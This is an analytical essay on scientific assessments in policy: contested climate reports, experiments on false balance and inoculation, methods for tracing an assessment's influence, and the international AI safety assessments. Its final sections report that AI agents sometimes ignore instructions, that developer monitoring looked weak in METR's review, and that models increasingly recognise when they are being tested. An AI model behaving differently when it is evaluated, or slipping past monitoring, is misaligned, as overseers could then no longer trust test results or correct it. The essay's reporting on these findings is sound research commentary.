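Young's orders forced the department to release the group's emails. The authors had mostly used private accounts. In one message that the Environmental Defense Fund published, a department official reminded them that outsiders could easily obtain emails sent to his work address. After the report came out, Koonin urged the others to keep most messages among themselves. He thought they had written nothing improper but worried that opponents would twist their words. The authors also helped word the department's press release. One suggested title described a report that "Challenges Common Misconceptions About Climate Change".

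Department staff reviewed a draft anonymously. RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026), a blog post by climate scientists hostile to the report, describes most of the staff reviewers' comments as critical and the resulting edits as trivial. Koonin wondered whether publishing the reviewers' draft would reveal "too much of how the sausage was made".

In *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, McKitrick (2026) found the lawsuit baffling, because Canadian politicians routinely ask groups of experts for reports and Canada has no comparable law. He also pointed out that the report was a draft and that the lawsuit had led to the group's work being suspended. Wright dissolved the group in September 2025, which interrupted the corrections Spencer had promised. The authors did not control the legal arrangements, and Curry conceded that the department had not completed the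 formalities, but the authors themselves chose to keep their messages off government accounts.

### The National Academies' reply

The National Academies began their own review in August 2025 and finished it in about six weeks, in time for EPA's comment deadline. They paid for it from two of their own endowments. E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate* reported that the committee, chaired by the biologist Shirley Tilghman, asked the public for evidence before writing its report and received more than 200 responses citing over 600 peer-reviewed articles. The committee concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute" and stronger than in 2009.

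In its proposal, EPA had made a legal argument about the Clean Air Act and had also claimed that the science behind the finding had become too doubtful. Meghan Greenfield, a former EPA lawyer, told E&E News in *Why EPA might purge climate skepticism from its endangerment repeal* that EPA could not plausibly sustain the scientific argument without the working group's report.

EPA dropped the scientific argument. In a footnote to the final rule, it wrote that it would not rely on the working group "in light of concerns raised by some commenters", according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. It also set aside the National Academies' report, arguing that the meaning of a statute is not a scientific question. The Academies, the judge and the scientists who commented had probably made the scientific argument too risky to defend in court, but they did not stop EPA from repealing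 the endangerment finding.

The working group did not cause the withdrawal either. The president had ordered the review of the finding six months before the group's report appeared, and the legal argument did not depend on the report. The final rule's claim that vehicle standards have no material effect on the climate does resemble the group's work, but EPA supported it with modelling done during and after the comment period. Environmental groups and 24 state attorneys general objected in April 2026 that the public never had a chance to comment on EPA's new analysis.

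The withdrawal is still in force. Seventeen health and environmental organisations filed the first of several lawsuits against it in February 2026. On 5 October the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the withdrawal while the case continues, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). The judges can decide the main question without ruling on climate science. If they accept EPA's reading of the act, later administrations could not use the act to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles unless Congress changed the law. If they reject that reading, EPA could return to the scientific argument, which it has not ruled out but has declined to adopt "at this time".

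### Telling dissent from manufactured doubt

People who can't judge the science can still find out who chose a panel's members, who paid for its work, who reviewed its text and whether outsiders can see the data and drafts. Official panels should have to answer the same questions.

| Panel | Who chose the members | Who paid | Who reviewed the text | Drafts and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPCC | Its founders and Heartland | Heartland's donors | Reviewers its editors chose | Not published |
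| Monsanto's glyphosate panels | A firm Monsanto hired | Monsanto | Journal reviewers, after Monsanto's edits | Emails released in lawsuits |
| Energy Department group | The energy secretary | US government | Anonymous department staff | Released under court order |
| National Academies, 2025 | The Academies | The Academies | Outside experts | Deliberations private |
| IPCC | Elected scientists, mostly from nominees | Governments | Outside experts and governments | Drafts and comments published afterwards |
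| IARC | IARC staff | Mostly governments | The working group itself | Drafts confidential |

IARC is the least open of the official bodies. Reuters reported in 2017 that ten changes were made to a draft of its glyphosate chapter on animal studies before publication, each removing or weakening a conclusion that the chemical had not caused tumours. IARC replied that drafts are confidential and that changes are a normal part of the group's discussions. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check. The National Academies are more open, although a sceptic could object that they had defended mainstream climate science for decades and began this study only after EPA had announced its plans.

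Knowing who funded a report helps readers decide how closely to check it, but not whether it is right. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the published temperature records, started a project called Berkeley Earth, partly funded by a foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch. His team published its data and methods, and in 2011 it confirmed that the world's land had warmed about as much as other scientists had reported. A reader who looked only at the funding would have dismissed this finding.

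Christy and Spencer had already shown how open dissent can work. Their satellite temperature record showed much less warming than thermometers did. Other scientists examined their methods and in 2005 found that a correction for the satellites' drift had the wrong sign. Christy and Spencer fixed the error, which raised their estimate of the warming. In Wright's group, however, they worked in private, and outside critics saw the report only after EPA had relied on it.

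### Experiments on false balance and advance warning

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Derek Koehler tested its effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told participants how many economists held each view on various questions, and also showed some participants one comment from each side. On questions where nearly all the economists agreed, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement than those who saw only the numbers.

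In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), Sander van der Linden and colleagues measured the damage done by misinformation and the effect of a possible remedy. They asked 2,167 Americans what share of climate scientists had concluded that people are changing the climate, showed them different messages and then asked again. One message gave the accurate figure of 97%. Another was a misleading petition which claimed that more than 31,000 American scientists saw no evidence of dangerous warming. Seitz had written the petition's covering letter in 1998.

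| What people read | Change in their estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The 97% message | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| The 97% message, then the petition | About 0 |
| The same, with a general warning in between | +6.5 |
| The same, with a detailed warning in between | +13 |

The petition almost completely cancelled the effect of the accurate message. The general warning, that some groups use misleading tactics to make scientists seem divided, preserved about a third of that effect (6.5 ÷ 20). The detailed version, which added that some signatures were fake and that fewer than 1% of the signers had a background in climate science, preserved about two-thirds.

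*Neutralizing Misinformation through Inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) also found that a balanced-looking news article made people, especially supporters of free markets, perceive less scientific agreement. Explaining the false-balance technique beforehand removed this effect.

*Psychological Inoculation Strategies to Fight Climate Disinformation across 12 Countries* (Spampatti and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, had less encouraging results. It tested six kinds of protective message on 6,816 people, who then read a series of real misleading statements. The statements weakened belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and positive feelings about climate action by 0.33, and the protective messages did almost nothing to prevent this. Most of the messages encouraged general attitudes, such as trust in scientists, whereas van der Linden's detailed warning exposed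 one petition. Advance warning therefore seems to work best when the person giving it knows which misleading claim is coming. These experiments also measured opinions within minutes, so their results may not apply to officials who hear from lobbyists for years.

### Rebuttal, inclusion, disclosure and silence

Rebuttal is the usual response to a counter-assessment, and it takes far more work than the original. More than 85 scientists wrote over 400 pages in reply to the Energy Department's five-author report. Carbon Brief's factcheck listed more than 100 false or misleading claims. Public Citizen's *Technical Comment Response to DOE CWG Report* (2025), submitted to the department, cited that factcheck. Curry answered in Climate Etc.'s *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025) that nearly all the published comments called passages misleading, and that the factual errors were mostly in names and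 citations. She accepted that several comments were useful and worth considering in a revision.

Where critics publish a rebuttal matters too. EPA has to respond to significant comments on the grounds it adopts for a rule. It received about 572,000 comments on its proposal, and the scientific argument drew the largest share. By dropping that argument, EPA avoided having to answer those comments in full. A public debate creates no such obligation and may bring back false balance. *Koonin's Continuing Calumnies* (Gavin 2026) reports that Christy, Koonin and McKitrick debated the climate scientist Andrew Dessler at the University of Texas in February 2026. Dessler could challenge their claims in front of an audience they might otherwise have had to themselves, but that audience saw three critics of mainstream climate science and only one defender.

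Including critics in the official panel works better when they have relevant expertise. DuPont's Mack McFarland helped produce the ozone measurements that his company then accepted. Inclusion does not always persuade critics, and Christy remained one after serving as a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 assessment. But it makes them present their objections to people who can test them, and makes it harder to claim that nobody would listen.

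Disclosure rules can reveal how a panel worked while the decision is still open. The public got the working group's emails less than six months after the lawsuit, whereas it waited about 40 years for the tobacco companies' most damaging documents. The rules are less effective at stopping a government from using a panel's work. Young refused to bar EPA from relying on the report, and in his final judgment he treated the release of the records as a sufficient remedy for the secrecy.

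It makes sense to ignore a counter-assessment that few people have noticed, since a rebuttal would draw attention to it. The IPCC lost little by not answering the NIPCC point by point. Nobody could sensibly ignore the Energy Department's report, because a regulator was already using it.

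## Testing whether an assessment changed anything

Cigarette companies and Monsanto paid for rival reviews because they expected the official ones to hurt their business. Their spending suggests that assessments matter, but companies can misjudge a threat, and it does not show how much a report changed. Better evidence comes from comparing countries, running experiments, questioning officials and tracing citations.

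### Comparing countries

The broadest comparison comes from the Global Environmental Assessment project, the Harvard-based research programme behind the 2006 book by Clark and colleagues. The project's researchers first defined influence as getting governments and others to adopt policies they would not otherwise have adopted. That definition missed effects that were indirect or took years, so they also looked for changes in who joined a debate, what those people wanted and how they described the problem. The wider definition makes it harder to conclude that an assessment failed, because at least one of these nearly always changes over a decade.

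Some of the project's researchers started with an assessment and looked for its effects. Others started with people who had a decision to make and asked what, if anything, they had taken from assessments. The second approach is less likely to exaggerate influence, since the answer can easily be "nothing".

Frank Biermann's *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* examines why global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in rich countries. It gives three main reasons: global environmental problems were low on India's agenda, the country had little capacity to research them independently, and few experts from developing countries took part in the assessments. These correspond roughly to weak salience, credibility and legitimacy. Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, examined India's part in the IPCC and how the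 country's own research fed into policy.

The three reasons may not be independent. A government that cares little about a problem will fund little research on it and have few experts to send. If low priority was the root cause, adding Indian authors would not have helped much. India also had no emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol, so its officials faced fewer decisions that an assessment could influence.

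Poland and Bulgaria are a closer match, since both had to bring their air-quality laws into line with the European Union's and both received economic assessments commissioned by the EU and the World Bank. Polish and Bulgarian officials and companies responded differently, and Liliana Andonova attributed this to how the assessments were produced, from collecting the data to writing the final reports. *Doing is Believing*, a paper on the same two countries, argues that people with conflicting interests accept such findings only if the assessors consult them widely during the work. It adds that it is hard to consult widely while keeping expertise separate from politics. Two countries are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in wealth or in the power of the electricity industry.

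Another study in the project suggests that politics can matter more than the assessment process. Stacy VanDeveer attributed the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe mostly to changes in the political context rather than in the assessments.

### The trouble with famous successes

Researchers know most about assessments that left good records, and these tend to be the famous ones. The National Research Council's *Case Studies of Global Change Assessments* covers only assessments that had aims similar to the American climate programme's and for which enough information was available. That selection was reasonable for a committee advising the programme, but the sample is a poor guide to assessments in general.

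Suppose governments acted on 10 of 100 assessments, and 9 of those 10 had consulted widely. Someone who studied only those 10 would conclude that consultation works. But if 81 of the other 90 had also consulted widely, then governments acted on 10% of the assessments that consulted widely (9 of 90) and 10% of those that didn't (1 of 10).

The National Research Council committee concluded that a clear mandate and steady support from whoever requested the work contributed to the success of the ozone assessments and an assessment of the Arctic climate. To know how much these features help in general, one would also have to count the failed assessments that had them.

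The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 is a well-documented failure. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) uses it as an example of low salience because its main intended readers, the members of the biodiversity treaty, had little interest in the questions it addressed. They largely ignored it. Few people want to write the history of an unused report, so most failures receive no such study.

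### Telling people that scientists agree

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who receives the information. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some of 1,104 Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. They used the results to propose the "gateway belief" model, in which the message raises people's estimate of scientific agreement, this strengthens their own belief and worry, and these in turn increase their support for action. In simplified form, the effect on support is

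indirect effect = a × b × c

where a is the message's effect on perceived agreement, b is how much belief rises with perceived agreement, and c is how much support rises with belief.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalysed the data in 2017. He found no significant difference in support for action between people who had seen the message and those who had not. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the model predicts a small indirect effect, which a direct comparison of the groups can easily miss. In 2019 they reported such an effect again among 6,301 Americans.

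The two sides were partly discussing different quantities. Kahan's comparison is the safer guide to the message's effect, because the experiment randomised only the message. The values of b and c are based on correlations, which could have other causes. For example, people who readily accept information in a survey might raise both their estimate of agreement and their stated support. However, a direct comparison like Kahan's needs a very large sample to detect a small effect.

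*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) had a much larger sample of 10,527 people, recruited online. Before seeing any message, participants' average estimate of scientific agreement was about 85%. About a third then read the 97% message, and another third read an unrelated one. The table gives the difference between these two groups in standard deviations (d). The last column converts d into the share of people who read the 97% message who would score above the comparison group's median, if scores follow a bell curve. A share of 50% would mean no effect.

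| Outcome | Effect (d) | 95% interval | Message readers above the comparison midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 54% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 51% |

The effect is smaller for outcomes further removed from the message. The remaining participants also read that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis, but this did not increase support either. People on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others, mainly because they started further from the true figure.

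The study can't show that the effect on support is exactly zero. A common rule of thumb for a simple trial with two groups is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

so reliably detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 40,000 people per group, and this study had about 3,500. It does make an effect much larger than 0.08 unlikely. The researchers also measured beliefs only after the message, so they could not test the full gateway model.

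Earlier experiments, most of them American, show the same pattern. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* cites two meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) that found effect sizes of only 0.09 to 0.12 on personal beliefs and worry. One of them found an effect of 0.56 on perceived agreement among scientists. The other, which included other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 interventions, including a consensus message, among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but only by 2.6%.

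A consensus message can change behaviour when it bears on a decision people make for themselves. In a 2022 study of about 2,100 Czechs, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told some participants that nearly 90% of doctors trusted the Covid-19 vaccines. Most participants had thought that doctors were far more divided. The message raised the vaccination rate by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted for at least nine months. Doctors' opinions are directly useful to someone deciding whether to get vaccinated, but a voter who learns that people are warming the planet still has to decide whether to support a carbon tax.

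These experiments test only one sentence from an assessment, and only on the public. They are good evidence that the sentence alone is unlikely to create demand for a policy. They can't show what happens when a minister's advisers spend three years helping to review a report.

### Asking officials and negotiators

Interviews can reveal things that documents leave out, such as a minister's private worry about seeming less green than the opposition. They are less reliable about causes, because few people can say what they would have done without a report, and a politician would rather credit science than party rivalry. The answers also depend on who is asked. Riousset and colleagues relied on the perceptions of people who had taken part in the UN's fifth Global Environment Outlook or the IPCC's 2014 volume on cutting emissions. Participants know how ideas spread through the meetings, but they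 have a stake in believing their work was worthwhile.

*Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), which draws lessons for a proposed panel on drug-resistant infections, combines more than 40 interviews, a survey of IPCC authors and direct observation, including of approval meetings and the first global stocktake. Watching negotiators use a report is better than asking them about it years later, though an observer still can't see what they would have done without the report.

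At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked negotiators and other policymakers to forecast global warming by 2100, then showed them climate models' projections and asked again. The policymakers gave the projections less weight than their own earlier opinions. They changed their forecasts more when they saw the individual models' results as well as the overall range. Business students who did the same exercise started with similar forecasts but ended closer to the models' projections. Experienced officials may therefore be harder to persuade than the volunteers in most experiments.

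In a 2021 study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly selected mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Informing the mayors made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. This is unusually clear evidence that research findings can change what governments do. But the letters were cheap, brought in money and had no organised opponents, so we can infer little from this result about how a government would respond to an assessment that called for closing coal mines.

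### Tracing citations

Another method is to search laws, official reports and parliamentary debates for references to an assessment. Databases of policy documents now make this possible on a large scale. In 2016 Lutz Bornmann and colleagues searched one such database for mentions of 191,276 research papers on climate change and found that only 1.2% were mentioned. The other papers may still have influenced policy, because officials often cite an IPCC report instead of the thousands of papers it reviews.

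Citations can also exaggerate influence. The official notes to Britain's Climate Change Act cite the Stern Review, although ministers had promised the bill before the Review came out. A government that has already chosen a policy has good reason to look for an authority that supports it. Rietig (2014) found that groups in the UN climate talks interpreted the same IPCC findings differently, according to their political aims. Groups' use of findings to decide what to do therefore overlapped with their use of them to win arguments, and a citation alone can't distinguish the two.

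The value of a citation as evidence depends on how likely it would have been anyway:

odds of influence afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the citation if the report had influence ÷ chance if it had none)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a report influenced a government's policy. If the government would cite the report 90% of the time when it had influence and 60% of the time when it had none, a citation raises the probability of influence to 60%. An unusual number in the policy that matches one in the report is much stronger evidence. If such a match would occur in 30% of cases with influence but only 2% without, finding one raises the probability from 50% to about 94%. These percentages are made up, but they show why looking for distinctive figures and phrases is better than counting references.

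### How to judge a single report

Each of these methods has gaps, so a judgement about one report should combine them. New Zealand's 2019 methane target, a cut of 24 to 47%, is a useful example because the range is distinctive.

The first step is to name the decision precisely. "New Zealand's climate policy" is too broad, because the IPCC's 2018 report could have influenced whether the country passed a law, whether the law treated methane separately from other gases, or how large the cut was. Each of these possible effects has to be tested separately.

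The next step is to find out what the main actors wanted before and after the report was published. Drafts, consultation papers and private letters are better sources than memoirs. New Zealand's governing parties had agreed in 2017 to introduce a climate law. In June 2018, four months before the IPCC reported, the government opened a consultation whose options included a separate goal for short-lived gases such as methane. So the report did not produce the law or the idea of treating methane separately. The methane target's range of 24 to 47% appeared only after the IPCC reported, and it matches the IPCC's pathways.

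The next step is to list the other possible causes and work out what evidence each would have left. Farmers wanted methane treated more leniently than carbon dioxide because it breaks down much faster in the air. Their lobbying could explain why methane got its own target, but not why the range was exactly 24 to 47%. If a rival cause explains the outcome just as well as the report does, nobody can tell which one caused it.

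Finally, look for a comparable place that did not have the report, and compare the change in each:

estimated effect = change where the report arrived − change where it did not

Comparing a place that had a report with one that did not works only if the two would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is difficult to do for cigarette consumption because news of the American report reached other countries too. Every government also knew of the IPCC's report. The next best comparison is with a similar place that had the same report but made a different choice. Ireland, like New Zealand, has a large cattle industry, but its 2021 climate law set no separate target for methane, so having the IPCC's pathways was not enough to produce one. New Zealand's government had its own reasons for wanting a methane target, and the report very probably determined the size of the cut.

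## Assessing the risks of AI: two international bodies and their reports

Governments have set up two international assessments of AI since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the dangers of the most capable systems, while a 40-member United Nations panel also reviews AI's benefits and its effects on society. Both mainly evaluate others' research, and neither may recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

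### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Bengio and his team published an interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. All three reports cover general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can perform many kinds of task.

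Under the original rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair picks the writers and has the final say on the wording. Each country at the summit could nominate one expert to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. When the advisers disagree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Bengio, the chair, does not need governments' agreement, whereas IPCC authors can lose a sentence because a few governments dislike it.

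*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists advisers from 30 countries, including one from the US Commerce Department. The next report lists advisers from 29 of those countries, all except the United States. American researchers still helped to write that report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on drafts.

The second report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in cyberattacks. Twelve companies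 had published or updated plans for managing the most serious risks, but most such measures were voluntary.

The 2025 report had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026, partly because the UN panel was going to cover the broader effects of AI.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs on single topics. It limits the panel to non-military AI. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose their conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer.

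More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Two of the 40 members are American professors. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions,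 including a state-owned bank.

The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains why in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, but rich countries firmly refused. Because governments could not agree on detailed rules, they left the panel to write its own. Britain's delegate urged the panel's members to publish how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements.

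| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Authors | Over 30 writers led by the chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
| Who settles the wording | The chair and writers | The panel, by "broad consensus" |
| Subject | Emerging risks of the most capable systems | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military |
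| Between annual reports | Short updates | Briefs on single topics |
| US government | Nominated an adviser for 2025 but not 2026 | Voted against the appointments |

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. In a preliminary report published on 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. The best score on a test of 2,500 very hard questions had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Scientists could not guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and there was growing evidence that some did not.

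The panel sometimes departs from its non-prescriptive mandate. It writes that "the most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture", meaning that regulation should cover how AI systems target and amplify persuasive material as well as what they produce. It also calls a UN-based platform a promising place for regular talks between governments and developers, which is advice about the role of its own parent organisation.

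Guterres kept his political message separate from the science. At the launch he told governments "Do not wait", then left the co-chairs to present the science, citing respect for the panel's independence (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The co-chairs were less careful to separate the two. In the press release (United Nations, 2026), Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and the human species were "too high", a judgment that depends on values as well as evidence.

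Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's first full report is due in 2027 and will inform the second Dialogue in New York that May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, also in 2027. The members will therefore write their first full report without knowing whether the panel will continue.

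### One chair for both assessments

Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research on which modern AI depends, so other scientists are unlikely to see either body as amateurish. Because he leads both, they can more easily divide the subject and use the same terms. His experience may also help explain how a new panel with no procedures produced a report in four months.

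The main drawback is that the two assessments are not independent, so a minister who reads the same warning in both has not received a second opinion. At least four other members of the UN panel helped with the 2025 Safety Report as writers or advisers. The panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report for some of its central claims, including that assurance about safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

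Bengio also campaigns for particular policies. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, he said that governments should license the most advanced AI, as they do medicines and nuclear power, and require its developers to carry liability insurance. Neither assessment recommends these measures, but a government that opposes them now has a reason to distrust both assessments. Surgeon General Terry barred anyone who had taken a public position on smoking from his committee, and a similar rule for AI would have excluded Bengio.

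Such a rule would probably do more harm than good in AI, because so many leading researchers have taken sides in public. A better safeguard would be for the panel to explain how it chooses its subjects. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel gave the most prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which are also the research interests of some of its best-known members. They do not question anyone's integrity. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. The preliminary report has long passages on language, children and inequality, so the charge of neglect seems overstated, but the report doesn't explain how the members ranked these subjects.

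The panel should show the same openness about its wider membership. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but Tucker and colleagues point out that it has not published the amounts they gave or its members' declarations of interest.

### What governments have done with the reports

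A government mentions an assessment when it praises, republishes or quotes it, and uses it when a finding changes its decisions. Mentions are common. For example, ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 Safety Report, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarised it on a web page, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

The first test of the Safety Report was the Paris AI summit of February 2025, a few days after publication. About 60 countries signed a statement there, but it mostly covered access to AI, jobs and sustainability, and set no limits on dangerous systems. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain had started the Safety Report and provided its secretariat, but this evidently did not commit the government to a joint position on AI.

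The Geneva Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The official summary stresses the gap between rich and poor countries, the need to build skills and infrastructure, and the protection of children and human rights. The panel's report covers all of these, but China had asked the panel in February to make capacity-building a core issue, and developing countries had wanted help with it for years. The governments may therefore have found their existing priorities in the report. The meeting's co-chairs wrote the summary, and it is not binding.

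The Safety Report's influence is easier to trace in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to regulate the largest AI models and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, cites the Safety Report and uses its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. In September 2025 the legislature passed SB 53, which cites the experts' work and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

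California did use the Safety Report, but only modestly. Newsom had asked for advice before the first full Safety Report came out, and the Californian experts drew on many other sources. One of their lead writers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, had also worked on the Safety Report and would have known the research anyway. The Safety Report probably helped to organise the argument for the law, but there is little sign that the law depended on it.

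The Safety Report's influence on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is harder to judge because Bengio was one of the experts the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting. Similarities between the two documents could have come from Bengio himself, even if no other drafter had read the report.

The most powerful governments have done the least with either assessment. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included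 this, according to Voice of America.

None of these phrases matches a distinctive finding in either assessment, and military AI is outside the UN panel's mandate. Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents after an earlier summit in September. That same month, Bengio asked the Security Council for a shared system for reporting incidents. But aviation has had incident reporting for decades, so officials could have thought of the idea without an AI assessment.

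The assessments also seem to have played no part in the most forceful intervention of 2026. Tucker and colleagues describe how, in June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The UN panel had not yet published anything, and the US government had not nominated anyone to advise on the 2026 Safety Report.

### Judging risks from incomplete evidence

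Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. Officials faced a similar choice over CFCs and could eventually settle it by measuring the ozone layer, but more of the evidence about AI is unavailable.

Companies hold much of the information needed to assess AI risks. The UN panel notes that they largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, showed how much this can matter when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because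 the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. An international panel relying on published documents would therefore have judged the safeguards too favourably.

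The UN panel can't close this gap under its present mandate, which is to synthesise and analyse existing research. The Ozone Trends Panel settled its dispute by reanalysing the raw measurements, but the AI panel has no right to obtain equivalent data. The technology trade group CCIA (2025) had asked for a similar mandate in a submission to the UN, rightly arguing that combining existing studies would be cheaper and faster than starting new research.

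Tucker and colleagues object that the panel criticises developers for testing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel did take some of its test scores from Epoch AI, an outside research group. The panel has few other sources, but it could state beside each important figure who produced it and whether anyone else had checked it.

AI capabilities also change while a report is being written. The first full Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach. Bengio added a note warning readers to keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments.

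The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software task AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. The growth over any period is

growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

so over the 12 months between annual reports, agents would become able to handle tasks between 3.3 and 8 times as long. A finding that agents can't yet do a week's work could be wrong before the next report appears.

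Some harms from AI can be studied through past cases. For example, researchers counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries over one year. But there is no series of past cases in which people lost control of a highly capable AI system. The 1964 smoking committee could compare tens of thousands of deaths, whereas those assessing this risk have to rely on laboratory experiments, near misses and arguments.

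The absence of a disaster so far is only weak reassurance. If the probability of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, a clean record of n years rules out only values of p above

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out an annual risk above 26%, but that would not reassure anyone worried about a risk of 1%. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, although the models change.

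Laboratory tests can supply many more trials than history, but those trials are informative only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were becoming more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave an example in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test.

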